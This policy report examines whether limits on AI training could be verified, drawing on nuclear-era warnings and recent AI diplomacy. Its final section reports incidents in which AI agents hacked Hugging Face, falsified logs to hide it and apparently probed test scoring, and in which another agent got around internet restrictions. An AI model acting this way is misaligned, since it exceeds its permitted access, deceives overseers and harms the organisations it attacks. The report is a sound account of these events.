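Estimates of the yearly gain vary, partly because it seems to depend on the size of the run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares an earlier estimate of a 22,000-fold gain over ten years, or about 2.7-fold a year, with a gain of perhaps only 20-fold for very small runs, or 1.35-fold a year. At the slower rate, the result in the example would still take about 4 × 10^25 FLOP after three years. A treaty would cover large runs, so the higher estimate is probably the better guide. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for newer models that matched older ones with less compute, but had too little data to tell whether the gain depends on scale.

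Progress also comes in sudden jumps that the average doesn't show. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes 72% of the measured gain for large training runs to the switch from an older type of network to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. A limit might therefore work for years and then fail within months of one discovery. Developers can also improve a model after training by giving it more time to reason, which a limit on training doesn't cover.

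### A full draft treaty

In November 2025, MIRI's Technical Governance Team published a draft treaty to stop anyone from building superintelligence until it can be done safely, possibly for decades. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. Some existing models took more compute to train than the ban would allow. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, for example, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, so people could keep using it, but nobody could train another model with that much compute.

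The United States and China would lead the coalition through an executive council, and each could also check compliance for itself. Police and intelligence agencies would use sales records, electricity data, informants and surprise inspections to find existing chips. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. Inspectors would have continuous physical access to the chips at monitored sites until engineers developed reliable checks built into the chips.

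At the speed assumed above, 16 chips would take about 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP, so a small group could cross the lower threshold unnoticed. Reaching the upper threshold of 10^24 FLOP would take about five years. After three years of threefold annual gains, though, the same 16 chips would need only about ten weeks to match a run that takes 10^24 FLOP today.

For this reason, Scher and colleagues would also restrict research on better algorithms, a step they call controversial and normally a bad idea. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute, and would monitor them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible methods, including search warrants and reviews of training code, though Scher warns that some aren't ready and others may prove undesirable.

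Checking limits on research looks like the weakest part of the plan. The Soviet germ weapons programme stayed hidden for years despite its size, and AI researchers can do some of their work with much less equipment. But without limits on research, the chip rules would become less effective every year.

Countries outside the treaty would face export controls on chips and the machines that make them. Violators would face diplomatic pressure and sanctions, and members could go on to disrupt a dangerous project by other means. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments don't yet have the will for any of this, and suggest starting with transparency measures. They also accept that if existing chips were left in place, a country that abandoned the treaty could move quickly, perhaps before others could respond.

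### Copies, secrets and cheating

A trained model is a set of files, so inspectors could account for every chip and still miss a stolen copy. Scher and colleagues reply that governments must act before anyone trains a dangerous model. Once such a model exists, governments would have to control how people use chips as well as how they train models, which would require much more intrusive checks. The reply is sound, but governments would have to agree before they had seen the danger.

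To confirm the size of a training run, inspectors might need to know how many chips a site has, how they are connected and what they are working on. A rival could use the same information to steal methods or plan an attack. Coe and Vaynman describe this trade-off for weapons. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) thinks AI makes the trade-off worse because better analysis can extract more from harmless-looking records. Years of electricity data, for example, might reveal a laboratory's schedule. Governments that fear such exposure will share less, which leaves more doubt about their compliance and leads their rivals to demand more access.

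Even with better instruments, states would still have to decide how much doubt about compliance to accept. Daley recalls that a dispute over the number of yearly inspections helped keep underground tests out of the 1963 test ban, and points out that neither side's number came from seismologists. Opponents of an AI treaty could similarly treat every imaginable way of cheating as proof that the treaty can't be verified.

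In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) expect that American companies would obey a treaty because courts would enforce it, but that China's government would ignore it. In a section that they say an AI model largely wrote, they add that the same system can draft a legal brief and then a phishing campaign, with no visible change for an inspector to find. Instead of a treaty, they want the United States to deny China advanced chips.

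Their evidence of smuggling is relevant. In 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that allegedly contained restricted Nvidia chips, and a Reuters review found at least eleven Chinese organisations seeking access to such chips through cloud services. But the same problem affects the export controls they favour, which also depend on knowing where chips go and who uses them. Their argument about a model's many uses is stronger against rules on how people use AI than against a limit on large training runs.

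### Agreeing on warning instead of limits

Daley suggests a more modest bargain for the United States and China. Each would announce any training run above an agreed size and let a joint body check the records, but both could still build whatever they liked. Governments would give up less than under a ban, and would be less likely to panic over a rival's surprise breakthrough.

The arrangement makes sense only if neither government expects a short lead to become permanent, because a government that was ahead and expected this would have good reason to keep its plans secret. The warning would also have to arrive during training, since by the end of training the developer could have copied the model. The arrangement would do little about loss of control, because a government can announce a training run and still be unable to control the resulting model.

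### Checking without seeing everything

Another response to the fear of spying is to build checks that reveal only whether a developer is following the rules. Kimpson (2026) tested one in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, using a coil around a chip's power cable to record 23.4 hours of current while the chip was idle, answering queries with a finished model, or training. Kimpson fitted a detector to the current from the first two activities, which an imagined treaty would allow, and had it flag anything that looked different. The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the time segments that contained training, including training disguised in five ways.

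The method depends on an honest recording of permitted work. If the operator secretly trains a model while inspectors make that recording, the detector will classify training as normal and may never raise an alarm. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the recording. Nobody has yet shown that the method works across thousands of chips run by a hostile government.

Inspectors could also replay parts of a training run. The developer would save the model at intervals, and inspectors would use a trusted computer to repeat a few randomly chosen stretches and check whether each one produces the next saved version. Baker and colleagues say researchers still need ways to detect code and data designed to fool such a test. Cryptographic proofs could in principle show that a computation followed the rules without revealing the model or data, but *OVIG* (2026) describes current systems as costly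 and hard to use for large training runs. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) lists seven problems that researchers must solve to make such proofs practical.

A device on the network could record the data entering and leaving a cluster of chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) gives a schematic design for a device that both sides could trust, but does not address undeclared sites.

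### Which tools exist now?

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rated 20 hardware-related methods and found that the ones a treaty would need most are the least developed. The table combines some of those ratings with evidence on other methods.

| Method | What it could show | State of development |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and electricity records | Large data centres | In use, but poor at finding small sites |
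| Cloud companies' billing records | Who used how many chips | In use, but only where companies cooperate |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and spying | Hidden sites and forbidden research | Usable now, with uncertain results |
| Software that classifies computing work | Whether chips are training AI | 95% accurate in cooperative tests; unproven against deception |
| Power sensors on chips | Whether chips are training AI | Early experiments |
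| Network recorders | What data enters and leaves a cluster | Designs |
| Cryptographic proofs | That a run followed the rules | Small-scale tests; too costly for large runs |
| Meters inside chips | How many operations a chip has done | Proposals without a working prototype |

Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop meters and similar controls, and another four years to get them into enough chips. That is five and a half to eight years. If the compute needed for a given result kept falling threefold each year, it would by then be 400 to 6,500 times lower than when the work began. Chip factories may also have spread to more countries, which would make new chips harder to track.

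Governments could start with the methods that already work and add better ones as they are developed. Baker notes that nuclear verification grew this way. The IAEA's first safeguards covered only research reactors, and the superpowers accepted inspections of medium-range missiles before long-range ones. But governments had decades to do this, and the amount of uranium in a bomb stayed the same throughout.

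## Do warnings of a catastrophe that has never happened change policy?

Governments would have to start building checks on AI before anyone had seen an AI catastrophe. They have been warned of unprecedented disasters before, and their responses suggest how much warnings alone can change policy. One of the earliest modern cases began among the physicists designing the atomic bomb.

### Could the bomb set fire to the air?

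At a meeting in Berkeley in 1942, the physicist Edward Teller warned that an atomic bomb might set off nuclear fusion in the atmosphere. If the explosion heated the air enough for nitrogen atoms to fuse, the energy they released might heat the surrounding air, and the reaction could spread around the world. Robert Oppenheimer went to Michigan to consult Arthur Compton, who ran the bomb project's laboratory in Chicago. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, they also discussed hydrogen in the oceans. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes Compton's later remark that it would have been "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity.

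Wiescher and Langanke (2024) write in *Manhattan Project astrophysics* that Compton and Oppenheimer concluded they needed experiments to rule the danger out. Hans Bethe, who led the theorists at Los Alamos, estimated that the chance was very low. But when the first bomb exploded in the Trinity test of July 1945, no one had yet measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse.

The calculation compares the rate at which hot air would gain energy from fusion with the rate at which it would lose energy as X-rays, which escape because air is transparent to them. The reaction can spread only if the gain exceeds the loss. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set this out in a secret report in August 1946, a year after Trinity. Where they lacked data, they assumed the worst, for example that nitrogen nuclei fused whenever they collided. Even then, losses exceeded gains at every temperature. The margin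 was narrowest at about 100 billion degrees, where losses were still about 1.6 times gains. Heating a ball of air 57 metres in radius to that temperature would take the complete fission of more than a million kilograms of material, while Trinity had fissioned about one kilogram.

The historian Alex Wellerstein writes on his blog, Restricted Data, that it isn't clear the scientists used exactly this reasoning before the test. Konopinski and Teller apparently wrote an earlier report in 1943, but he has not seen it. The 1946 report ends less confidently than it begins, citing "the absence of satisfactory experimental foundations" and calling further work highly desirable.

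The best-known figure for the risk is probably meaningless as an estimate. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck reported that Compton would have stopped the test if the chance of global catastrophe exceeded three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly less. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, found nothing in the physics that would produce such a number. Bethe told him through an intermediary that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. Kent still thinks the figure shows roughly what risk Compton considered acceptable, since Compton never corrected Buck's account. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone is equivalent to about 7,000 expected deaths.

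Nobody outside the project reviewed the decision to go ahead. According to a reader's comment on Wellerstein's blog, Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear planner, found no evidence that the scientists ever told civilian leaders about the danger. General Groves had at least heard it joked about. *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn*, a history of the test, says Enrico Fermi took bets on whether the bomb would destroy the world. The betting annoyed Groves until he decided it had calmed people's nerves.

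Percy Bridgman, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist, objected the following year, when the military planned to explode a bomb under water. He admitted he knew little nuclear physics, but to him, as an outsider, the case for running "even the slightest risk of such a colossal catastrophe" looked very weak. He worried mainly that the public would turn against science if it learned how thin the safety argument was. His letter reached Groves, but Wellerstein cannot tell whether it changed anything.

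In the early 1950s, scientists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory finally measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, using an accelerator built for the purpose, and found the chance smaller than Teller's group had assumed. In 1979 two other physicists calculated that igniting the oceans would take a bomb of 20 million megatons and twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as they contain.

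The warning led to calculations and later to an accelerator, which cost little compared with the bomb, but it did not delay the test. The scientists had calculated that there was no danger, so the episode doesn't show that they would have ignored a real one. It does show that the people judging the risk also wanted the experiment to succeed.

Physicists had a similar argument in 1999 about a new particle collider at Brookhaven. Some people feared that it might create a form of matter that would consume the Earth. The physicists who assessed the danger at first wrote that even an upper limit of about 1 in 10,000 on the chance of disaster left "a comfortable margin of error". They withdrew such reassurances after Kent criticised them, although they still thought theoretical arguments ruled out a disaster. Kent recommends that society agree on how much risk is acceptable well before any such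 experiment, and that experts with no stake in it join the debate.

### Nuclear winter

In December 1983 Carl Sagan and four colleagues published a warning that nuclear war could cause a "nuclear winter". Smoke from burning cities would rise above the rain clouds and absorb sunlight. This would warm the upper air and keep the soot aloft, while the ground became dark and very cold, even in summer. Countries that stayed out of the war would suffer too. Sagan concluded that a government might destroy itself by launching a first strike, even if its enemy never fired back.

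Sagan (1983) also expected resistance to the finding that nuclear war could end civilisation, because officials might take it as "a retroactive rebuke" to everyone responsible for the arms race.

Teller, by then at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, became the best-known critic. He called Sagan a "propagandizer" (Ross, 2025, *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*), but he mostly argued that the effects were too uncertain. He did not deny that the climate might cool. Better models soon predicted less extreme cold, which some scientists called "nuclear autumn". The journalist Andrew Revkin told The World (2016) that by then the theory "kind of already did the job".

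The American government responded to warnings of nuclear winter mostly with research. Declassified documents at the National Security Archive include a 1983 Livermore study that also predicted dramatic effects on temperatures from a nuclear exchange, and a 1988 study by several agencies that predicted severe disruption of food supplies. A 1985 report for the Pentagon, which did not represent official policy, questioned whether civil defence plans and the choice of targets still made sense, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Report Warns Pentagon of Perils of a Nuclear Winter*. The agency responsible for civil defence admitted that it had not examined the long-range implications.

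People on both sides of the nuclear debate used the theory of nuclear winter to support what they already believed. According to Rueter and Kalil's *Nuclear Strategy and Nuclear Winter*, hawks saw it as a reason for limited nuclear strikes, new weapons that would do less environmental damage, and missile defence, while doves saw it as a reason for arms control. Even officials who accepted the science could therefore disagree completely about what to do.

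Ronald Reagan mentioned nuclear winter in a February 1985 interview, in footage used by Retro Report. He said many reputable scientists thought a nuclear war would have no winner because it would "wipe out the Earth as we know it". But he had already said in April 1982, before the theory was public, that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought.

Mikhail Gorbachev gave the theory more credit. He told Salon (2000) that learning about nuclear winter from Russian and American models had been "a great stimulus to us". In a later interview with Der Spiegel (2015), he also cited the economic burden of the arms race and the 1986 accident at the Chernobyl nuclear power station. Leaders often give flattering reasons for their decisions years afterwards, and crediting scientists is more flattering than admitting that the country couldn't afford the arms race. There is little evidence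 from the time to check his memory against. The private views of Soviet leaders were not known, according to an American intelligence assessment reproduced in The Black Vault's *The Soviet Approach to Nuclear Winter, December 1984*. Gorbachev took power three months after that assessment.

Rubinson (2014), in *The Global Effects of Nuclear Winter*, says historians have mostly dismissed nuclear winter as a political campaign, but he argues that it influenced debate in both the United States and the Soviet Union. A review for H-Diplo/ISSF considers his work on Soviet documents the more original part. It is harder to show that nuclear winter influenced a treaty. Wittner, in *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament*, draws on interviews with former officials to argue that Reagan's government listened to critics of the arms race, contrary to the claim that the American build-up forced Moscow to negotiate.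 Even if he is right, those critics had many arguments besides nuclear winter, so their influence doesn't show that this warning changed policy.

The terms of the treaties don't suggest that fear of nuclear winter shaped them. Someone worried about nuclear winter would want far fewer warheads aimed at cities. The missiles that the INF Treaty abolished carried only a small share of the world's warheads, and both countries were allowed to keep those warheads. The treaty reduced the danger of a sudden attack in Europe much more than it reduced the amount of smoke a war could produce. Fear of nuclear winter may have strengthened Gorbachev's wish for disarmament, but the evidence for that comes mostly from his own statements.

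### What scientists think of nuclear winter now

The science of nuclear war's environmental effects remains unsettled after more than forty years. A committee appointed at the request of Congress reviewed it in the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (June 2025). The committee proposed four scenarios for future studies, using 2,000, 400, 150 and one warhead, because some earlier researchers had assumed wars with tens of thousands. It did no modelling and did not estimate any scenario's outcome.

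Most studies agree that a large amount of soot in the stratosphere would cool the planet, but they disagree about how much would get there. Rain removes soot from the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, while soot in the stratosphere can stay for years. How high the smoke rises depends on how fiercely a modern city would burn, which nobody knows well. Buildings have changed since the firestorms of the Second World War, and a nuclear blast might either put out fires or leave rubble that smoulders and spreads them. Estimating the effects on temperature, then harvests, then trade adds more uncertainty at each step. The committee recommended that research groups run the same cases through different models and compare the results.

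Ross points out that the scientists divide largely by employer. Those at universities and civilian agencies have generally found a severe danger, and those at the weapons laboratories a smaller one. He sides with the civilian scientists and complains that the laboratories don't work with them. An employer's interest is a reason to check a result carefully, but it doesn't show whose model of a burning city is right.

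An independent panel set up by the United Nations to study the effects of nuclear war is to report in 2027, according to UNODA's *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*. Its chair, Ana María Cetto, said at an event described in Pugwash's *NPT side event “Effects of a Nuclear War”* (2026) that this will be the UN's fourth study of the subject. Ross writes that it will be the first since 1988.

### Asteroids

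The warning about asteroids had solid evidence and few opponents. In 1980 Luis Alvarez and colleagues proposed that an asteroid impact had killed the dinosaurs, after finding a thin layer of iridium, a metal much more common in asteroids than in the Earth's crust, in rocks of the right age. In 1989 an asteroid a few hundred metres wide passed Earth at less than twice the Moon's distance, and astronomers noticed it only afterwards. Congress asked NASA to study the danger. In 1992 NASA's advisers proposed the Spaceguard Survey, a network of six telescopes that would cost about $50 million to build and $10 million a year to run, but NASA did not fund it.

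In July 1994 more than twenty pieces of comet Shoemaker–Levy 9 struck Jupiter and left dark marks, some as wide as the Earth. The impacts hurt nobody, but they let people watch the kind of event that astronomers had been describing. While they were still going on, a committee of the House of Representatives voted to make NASA plan a search for large asteroids. In 1998 NASA committed itself to finding 90% of near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre wide within ten years. It spent only a few million dollars a year on the search and reached the target around 2011.

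In 2005 Congress set the harder target of finding, by 2020, 90% of near-Earth asteroids at least 140 metres wide. An asteroid that size could devastate a region. No impact had prompted the law, and Congress did not provide enough money to carry it out. By 2025 astronomers had found fewer than half of them.

On 15 February 2013 an asteroid about 20 metres wide exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk. The shock wave broke windows across the city and injured about 1,500 people, mostly with flying glass. Nobody detected the asteroid beforehand, because it approached from the direction of the Sun. NASA's annual budget for finding and tracking asteroids rose from about $4 million in 2009 to $40 million in 2014. Nearly half of that increase came before Chelyabinsk, so the explosion can't have caused all of it.

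NASA's 2022 DART test, which hit the small asteroid Dimorphos, cost about $325 million. That was expensive for asteroid defence, but only slightly more than 1% of what NASA spent in one year. An infrared telescope designed to find most of the undiscovered 140-metre asteroids will cost more than $1 billion, and NASA delayed it by about two years to pay for other missions.

Astronomers discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4, about 60 metres wide, on 27 December 2024. By late January 2025 they gave it more than a 1% chance of hitting the Earth in December 2032, the threshold at which an international warning network, created after the 2013 Chelyabinsk meteor, had agreed to notify governments. The estimate reached 3.1% on 18 February and fell almost to zero within a week.

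The rise was a normal result of better measurements. Suppose astronomers know only that an asteroid will cross a line a million kilometres long, and that the Earth, about 12,700 km across, lies somewhere on it. The chance of an impact is about 1.3%. If better measurements shorten the line to 400,000 km and the Earth is still on it, the chance rises to about 3.2%. Another measurement may then show that the asteroid will miss. In most such cases the estimated danger grows before it disappears, and people who don't expect this may conclude that astronomers raised a false alarm.

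The response to the asteroid 2024 YR4 was quick and orderly, but it consisted of telescope observations and meetings. Governments had already agreed on thresholds, so they did not have to decide in a hurry who should be told what. They never had to decide whether to pay for a mission to deflect the asteroid.

### Do disasters lead to policy or only to attention?

Political scientists call an event such as the Chelyabinsk explosion a focusing event, because it suddenly moves a problem up the political agenda. Thomas Birkland, who has studied focusing events since the 1990s, defines them as sudden, fairly rare events that cause or could cause harm, and that officials and the public learn about at almost the same time. Slow dangers such as climate change rarely produce them.

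Birkland's 1997 book *After Disaster* compared hurricanes, earthquakes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. Attention usually rose after each event, but laws changed mainly when organised people already had proposals ready. Congress had argued for about fifteen years over who should pay for oil spills when the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in March 1989. It passed the Oil Pollution Act the following year. Engineers and scientists who worked on earthquakes were also well organised and could use each disaster to press for better buildings, while the community working on hurricanes was much weaker.

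Broader evidence is less encouraging than individual successes. Daniel Nohrstedt and colleagues studied 85 countries over eight years and found that those with more frequent or more severe natural disasters generally did not do more to improve their policies for reducing disaster risk (*Nature Communications*, 2021). This held even after allowing for income and for how good the policies were at the start. Such averages may miss an exceptional catastrophe that transforms policy, but they are strong evidence against the idea that suffering a disaster reliably leads governments to try to prevent the next.

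Voters may be part of the reason. In a 2009 study comparing American election results with federal disaster spending, Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found that voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster but not for spending on preparedness. Yet the researchers estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 in future damage.

Visible harm doesn't guarantee action. COVID-19 killed millions of people, but WHO's members still haven't finished the annex that would let their Pandemic Agreement take effect.

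### How people judge warnings of extinction

Warnings about AI often rely on the word "extinction", on the assumption that people see it as far worse than other disasters. Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber tested this in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), with 2,507 people in Britain and the United States. In a comparison adapted from Derek Parfit, participants considered no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. They then said whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dying, or between 80% and everyone dying.

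Only about a quarter chose the second difference, which is the answer Parfit would have given. The researchers gave other groups altered versions:

- Nearly half chose it when the victims were zebras, or when the catastrophe made people infertile without killing anyone.
- About half chose it when the question told them to consider the long-term consequences.
- About three-quarters chose it when survival would lead to a very good and long-lasting future.

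Most people in the study thought extinction was bad and that society should try to prevent it. They seem to have focused on the people who would die, which makes the death of 80% of people almost as terrible as the death of everyone. When the question drew attention away from those deaths or towards the future, more participants saw extinction as uniquely bad. Campaigners who say "extinction" instead of "billions of deaths" may therefore add less urgency than they expect.

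Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found no evidence for another concern, that talk of extinction draws attention away from harm AI is already doing, such as biased decisions and false information. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, their 2025 paper, reports three experiments with 10,800 participants. They randomly assigned people to read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits, then measured their concerns. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. In every group, people worried more about present harms than about catastrophe.

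That is good evidence against a simple version of the distraction argument, in which people have a fixed amount of worry. It is weaker evidence about politics, because a reader can worry about two things at once, but a parliament has limited time for legislation and a research agency has a limited budget. The experiments also measured opinions soon after people saw a few headlines, so we can learn little from them about the effects of years of news coverage.

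### Concern without priority

Many Americans express concern about AI catastrophe when pollsters ask about it directly. In a YouGov poll in mid-2025, about four in ten were at least somewhat concerned that AI might end the human race. Soon after the Center for AI Safety published its statement in 2023, 59% of some 2,400 Americans surveyed by the research group Rethink Priorities agreed with it. But only about 4% chose AI when the same survey had them pick which of several dangers was most likely to cause human extinction, and nuclear war was the most common choice.

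Experts and executives rank AI higher when they look further ahead. The World Economic Forum asked more than 1,300 of them to rate 33 risks for its *Global Risks Report 2026*. Harmful outcomes of AI ranked thirtieth over the next two years and fifth over the next ten. Extreme weather ranked first on the ten-year list, and neither infectious disease nor weapons of mass destruction made its top ten. The AI category covers much more than extinction, including job losses and the misuse of ordinary systems, so the ranking does not mean respondents expect AI to kill more people than a nuclear war would.

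Support for strict rules also looks high. In an October 2025 poll for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, 64% of 2,000 American adults said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe, or that nobody should ever develop it. But respondents didn't have to say whether they would accept slower economic growth, or vote for a candidate they otherwise disliked, to get such rules.

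The problems people name without a prompt are a better measure of political priority. When Gallup asked Americans in 2025 to name the country's most important problem, they mostly named the government, immigration or the economy, and very few mentioned AI. Low-priority concern about AI can let politicians act without much opposition from voters, but it gives them little reason to take on a powerful industry. It can also change quickly after an incident that people see for themselves.

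### Cheap precautions and costly ones

The cases differ in what the warning asked people to give up.

| Warning and response | Main evidence at the time | Cost of the response | Did a visible event come first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atmospheric ignition: calculations, 1942–46 | Theory | Very low | No |
| Nuclear winter: research programmes, 1980s | Climate models | Low | No |
| Large asteroids: NASA survey, 1998 | Craters, rocks and observations | A few million dollars a year | Yes, on Jupiter |
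| Smaller asteroids: bigger budgets and DART, from 2013 | Observations | Hundreds of millions of dollars | Yes, at Chelyabinsk |
| Ozone loss: American ban on most CFC sprays, 1978 | Laboratory chemistry | Low, since other sprays existed | No |
| Ozone loss: treaty to halve CFCs, 1987 | Theory and measurements | Moderate | Yes, the ozone hole |
| Ozone loss: full phase-out of CFCs, 1990 | A confirmed cause of the hole | Higher, with aid for poorer countries | Yes |

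People have repeatedly taken easy precautions because of a theory alone. Biologists did so when they paused recombinant DNA research in 1974, and those who now oppose mirror life are doing the same. More demanding measures usually came after something people could see. Ozone is the best test, because the same warning produced both kinds of response. The United States gave up CFC sprays because of a prediction, but governments agreed to limit CFCs in refrigeration and industry only after scientists discovered the Antarctic ozone hole.

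The ozone record also weakens the rule. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol before scientists knew that CFCs caused the ozone hole, and American officials already expected the benefits to far exceed the costs. The discovery of the hole may still have helped, but that expectation may have mattered just as much.

Timing could also explain part of the pattern. Costly agreements take longer to negotiate, so an alarming event is more likely to happen before negotiations end, whether or not it affects the outcome.

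The year 2000 computer problem is an exception. Many older programs stored only the last two digits of the year and might treat 2000 as 1900. Companies and governments spent an estimated $300 billion or more on repairs before any large failure had happened. However, the deadline was certain, engineers could set a computer's clock forward and watch it fail, and each company that paid for repairs protected its own business without having to trust a rival. This suggests that a convincing demonstration can sometimes prompt action without a disaster, at least when those who pay for the precaution also benefit from it.

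## How far have governments and companies coordinated on AI?

By early December 2026, no treaty limited how powerful an AI system anyone could build. Governments had agreed on declarations, testing institutes and a promised channel for warnings between the United States and China, and a few companies had temporarily stopped some of their work. Some of these steps followed arguments about what AI might do, and others followed visible incidents, none of them catastrophic.

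### From one sentence to a summit

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no leading laboratory announced a pause. The Center for AI Safety published its statement that May, six months after ChatGPT had brought AI to public attention. The statement demanded nothing specific, which made it easier for politicians to endorse.

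Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, announced an international summit on AI safety eight days after the statement appeared. The statement probably helped prompt the summit, but Sunak had met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic the week before its release. In September Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the statement in her annual address.

In November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in England acknowledging that AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The declaration set no limits, so the signatories gave up very little by signing it. The more practical result was that Britain and the United States each set up an AI safety institute, a new kind of government body, to test advanced models. Leading companies also agreed to let governments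 test models before release.

At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Zhipu AI from China, made a stronger promise to publish the level of risk they each considered intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep the risk below that level. But each company chose its own threshold and judged its own compliance. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking the promise by releasing its Gemini 2.5 Pro model before publishing details of the safety tests. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments.

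Arguments persuaded governments to go this far. ChatGPT helped by showing millions of people what the technology could do, and it did so without causing large-scale harm.

### The summits turn to investment

The Paris summit of February 2025 had "action" in its title instead of "safety". President Macron announced €109 billion of investment in French AI there. JD Vance, the American vice-president, told delegates that nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety". About 60 countries, including China, signed the closing statement, but the United States and Britain did not. Britain then renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the United States renamed its own the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. At the New Delhi summit a year later, India promoted investment pledges of more than $200 billion.

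The United States had a new president, and weeks before the Paris summit the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a model that convinced many Americans that China was close behind. Fear of losing a race, which also rests on predictions about the future, pushed governments away from restraint, even though no new evidence had shown that AI was safe.

The United Nations continued without American support. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and scheduled the first dialogue for Geneva in July 2026. When the Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour, and the United States and Paraguay voted against.

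The panel is due to report every year, which suits AI better than the climate panel's much longer cycle. But it is not allowed to recommend policies or study military AI. There is also no AI treaty for governments to tighten in response to its reports, as there was for the ozone panels.

### Washington and Beijing begin to talk

President Biden and Xi Jinping authorised official talks on AI when they met in California in November 2023. A large American delegation went to Geneva the following May with high hopes. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegates dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned the discussion to export controls on chips. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said Beijing naturally saw any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap".

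The two presidents still reached one agreement, in Peru in November 2024, when they affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This would allow a government to let an AI system interpret radar data and recommend a launch, as long as a person made the decision. The Soviet system of 1983 would have complied, because it left Stanislav Petrov to judge a computer's warning. The agreement is therefore narrower than the Los Angeles Times suggests when it describes it as keeping AI out of nuclear command and control.

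That gap may matter in practice. War on the Rocks (2026) reports that a false intelligence report written by AI nearly "started a war" between the United States and China in the spring of 2026, while American forces were fighting Iran. It also cites research in which some language models, including DeepSeek's, were more likely to recommend nuclear options in simulated crises.

Sullivan urged the incoming Trump team to continue the talks, but found them uninterested. He thought this changed within a few weeks in spring 2026, when Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos, a model so good at breaking into computer systems that the company restricted access to it. Shortly before Trump's visit to Beijing in May, a senior American official said the White House wanted a channel for communicating about AI.

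Mythos had caused no disaster, but officials could now see a specific ability in a finished system, rather than just hear the familiar argument that AI might become dangerous. The most immediate threat was also to American banks and government databases, so the administration could take it seriously without holding any view on human extinction.

Aalok Mehta, who directs an AI centre at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told the newspaper that almost no American policymakers favoured formal talks with China on governing AI, because they saw a winner-takes-all race.

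### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 AI agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their hacking abilities. Reuters, as cited by VOA, reported that nearly 700 agents took part and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. METR investigated and concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

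The agents acted against their operators' intentions and attacked a real company. The incident was not a full loss of control, because OpenAI was able to stop them, though not quickly. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI worked out only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. On 20 September another of its agents got around restrictions on internet access. OpenAI then said it would pause all other training, testing and tool-using work with its most capable models. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra. After its models broke into the systems of three organisations during badly configured tests, Anthropic stopped its external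 hacking tests and paused some riskier training for several weeks.

These pauses are the most costly restraint that any AI company has shown, and each followed an incident. But a company that has just lost track of its agents has commercial and legal reasons to stop and repair its systems, even if it isn't worried about the wider world. The pauses weren't coordination in the sense used here, because neither company stopped on the understanding that its rivals would too. They also didn't delay development for long, and Epoch AI was testing a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, before the end of the year.

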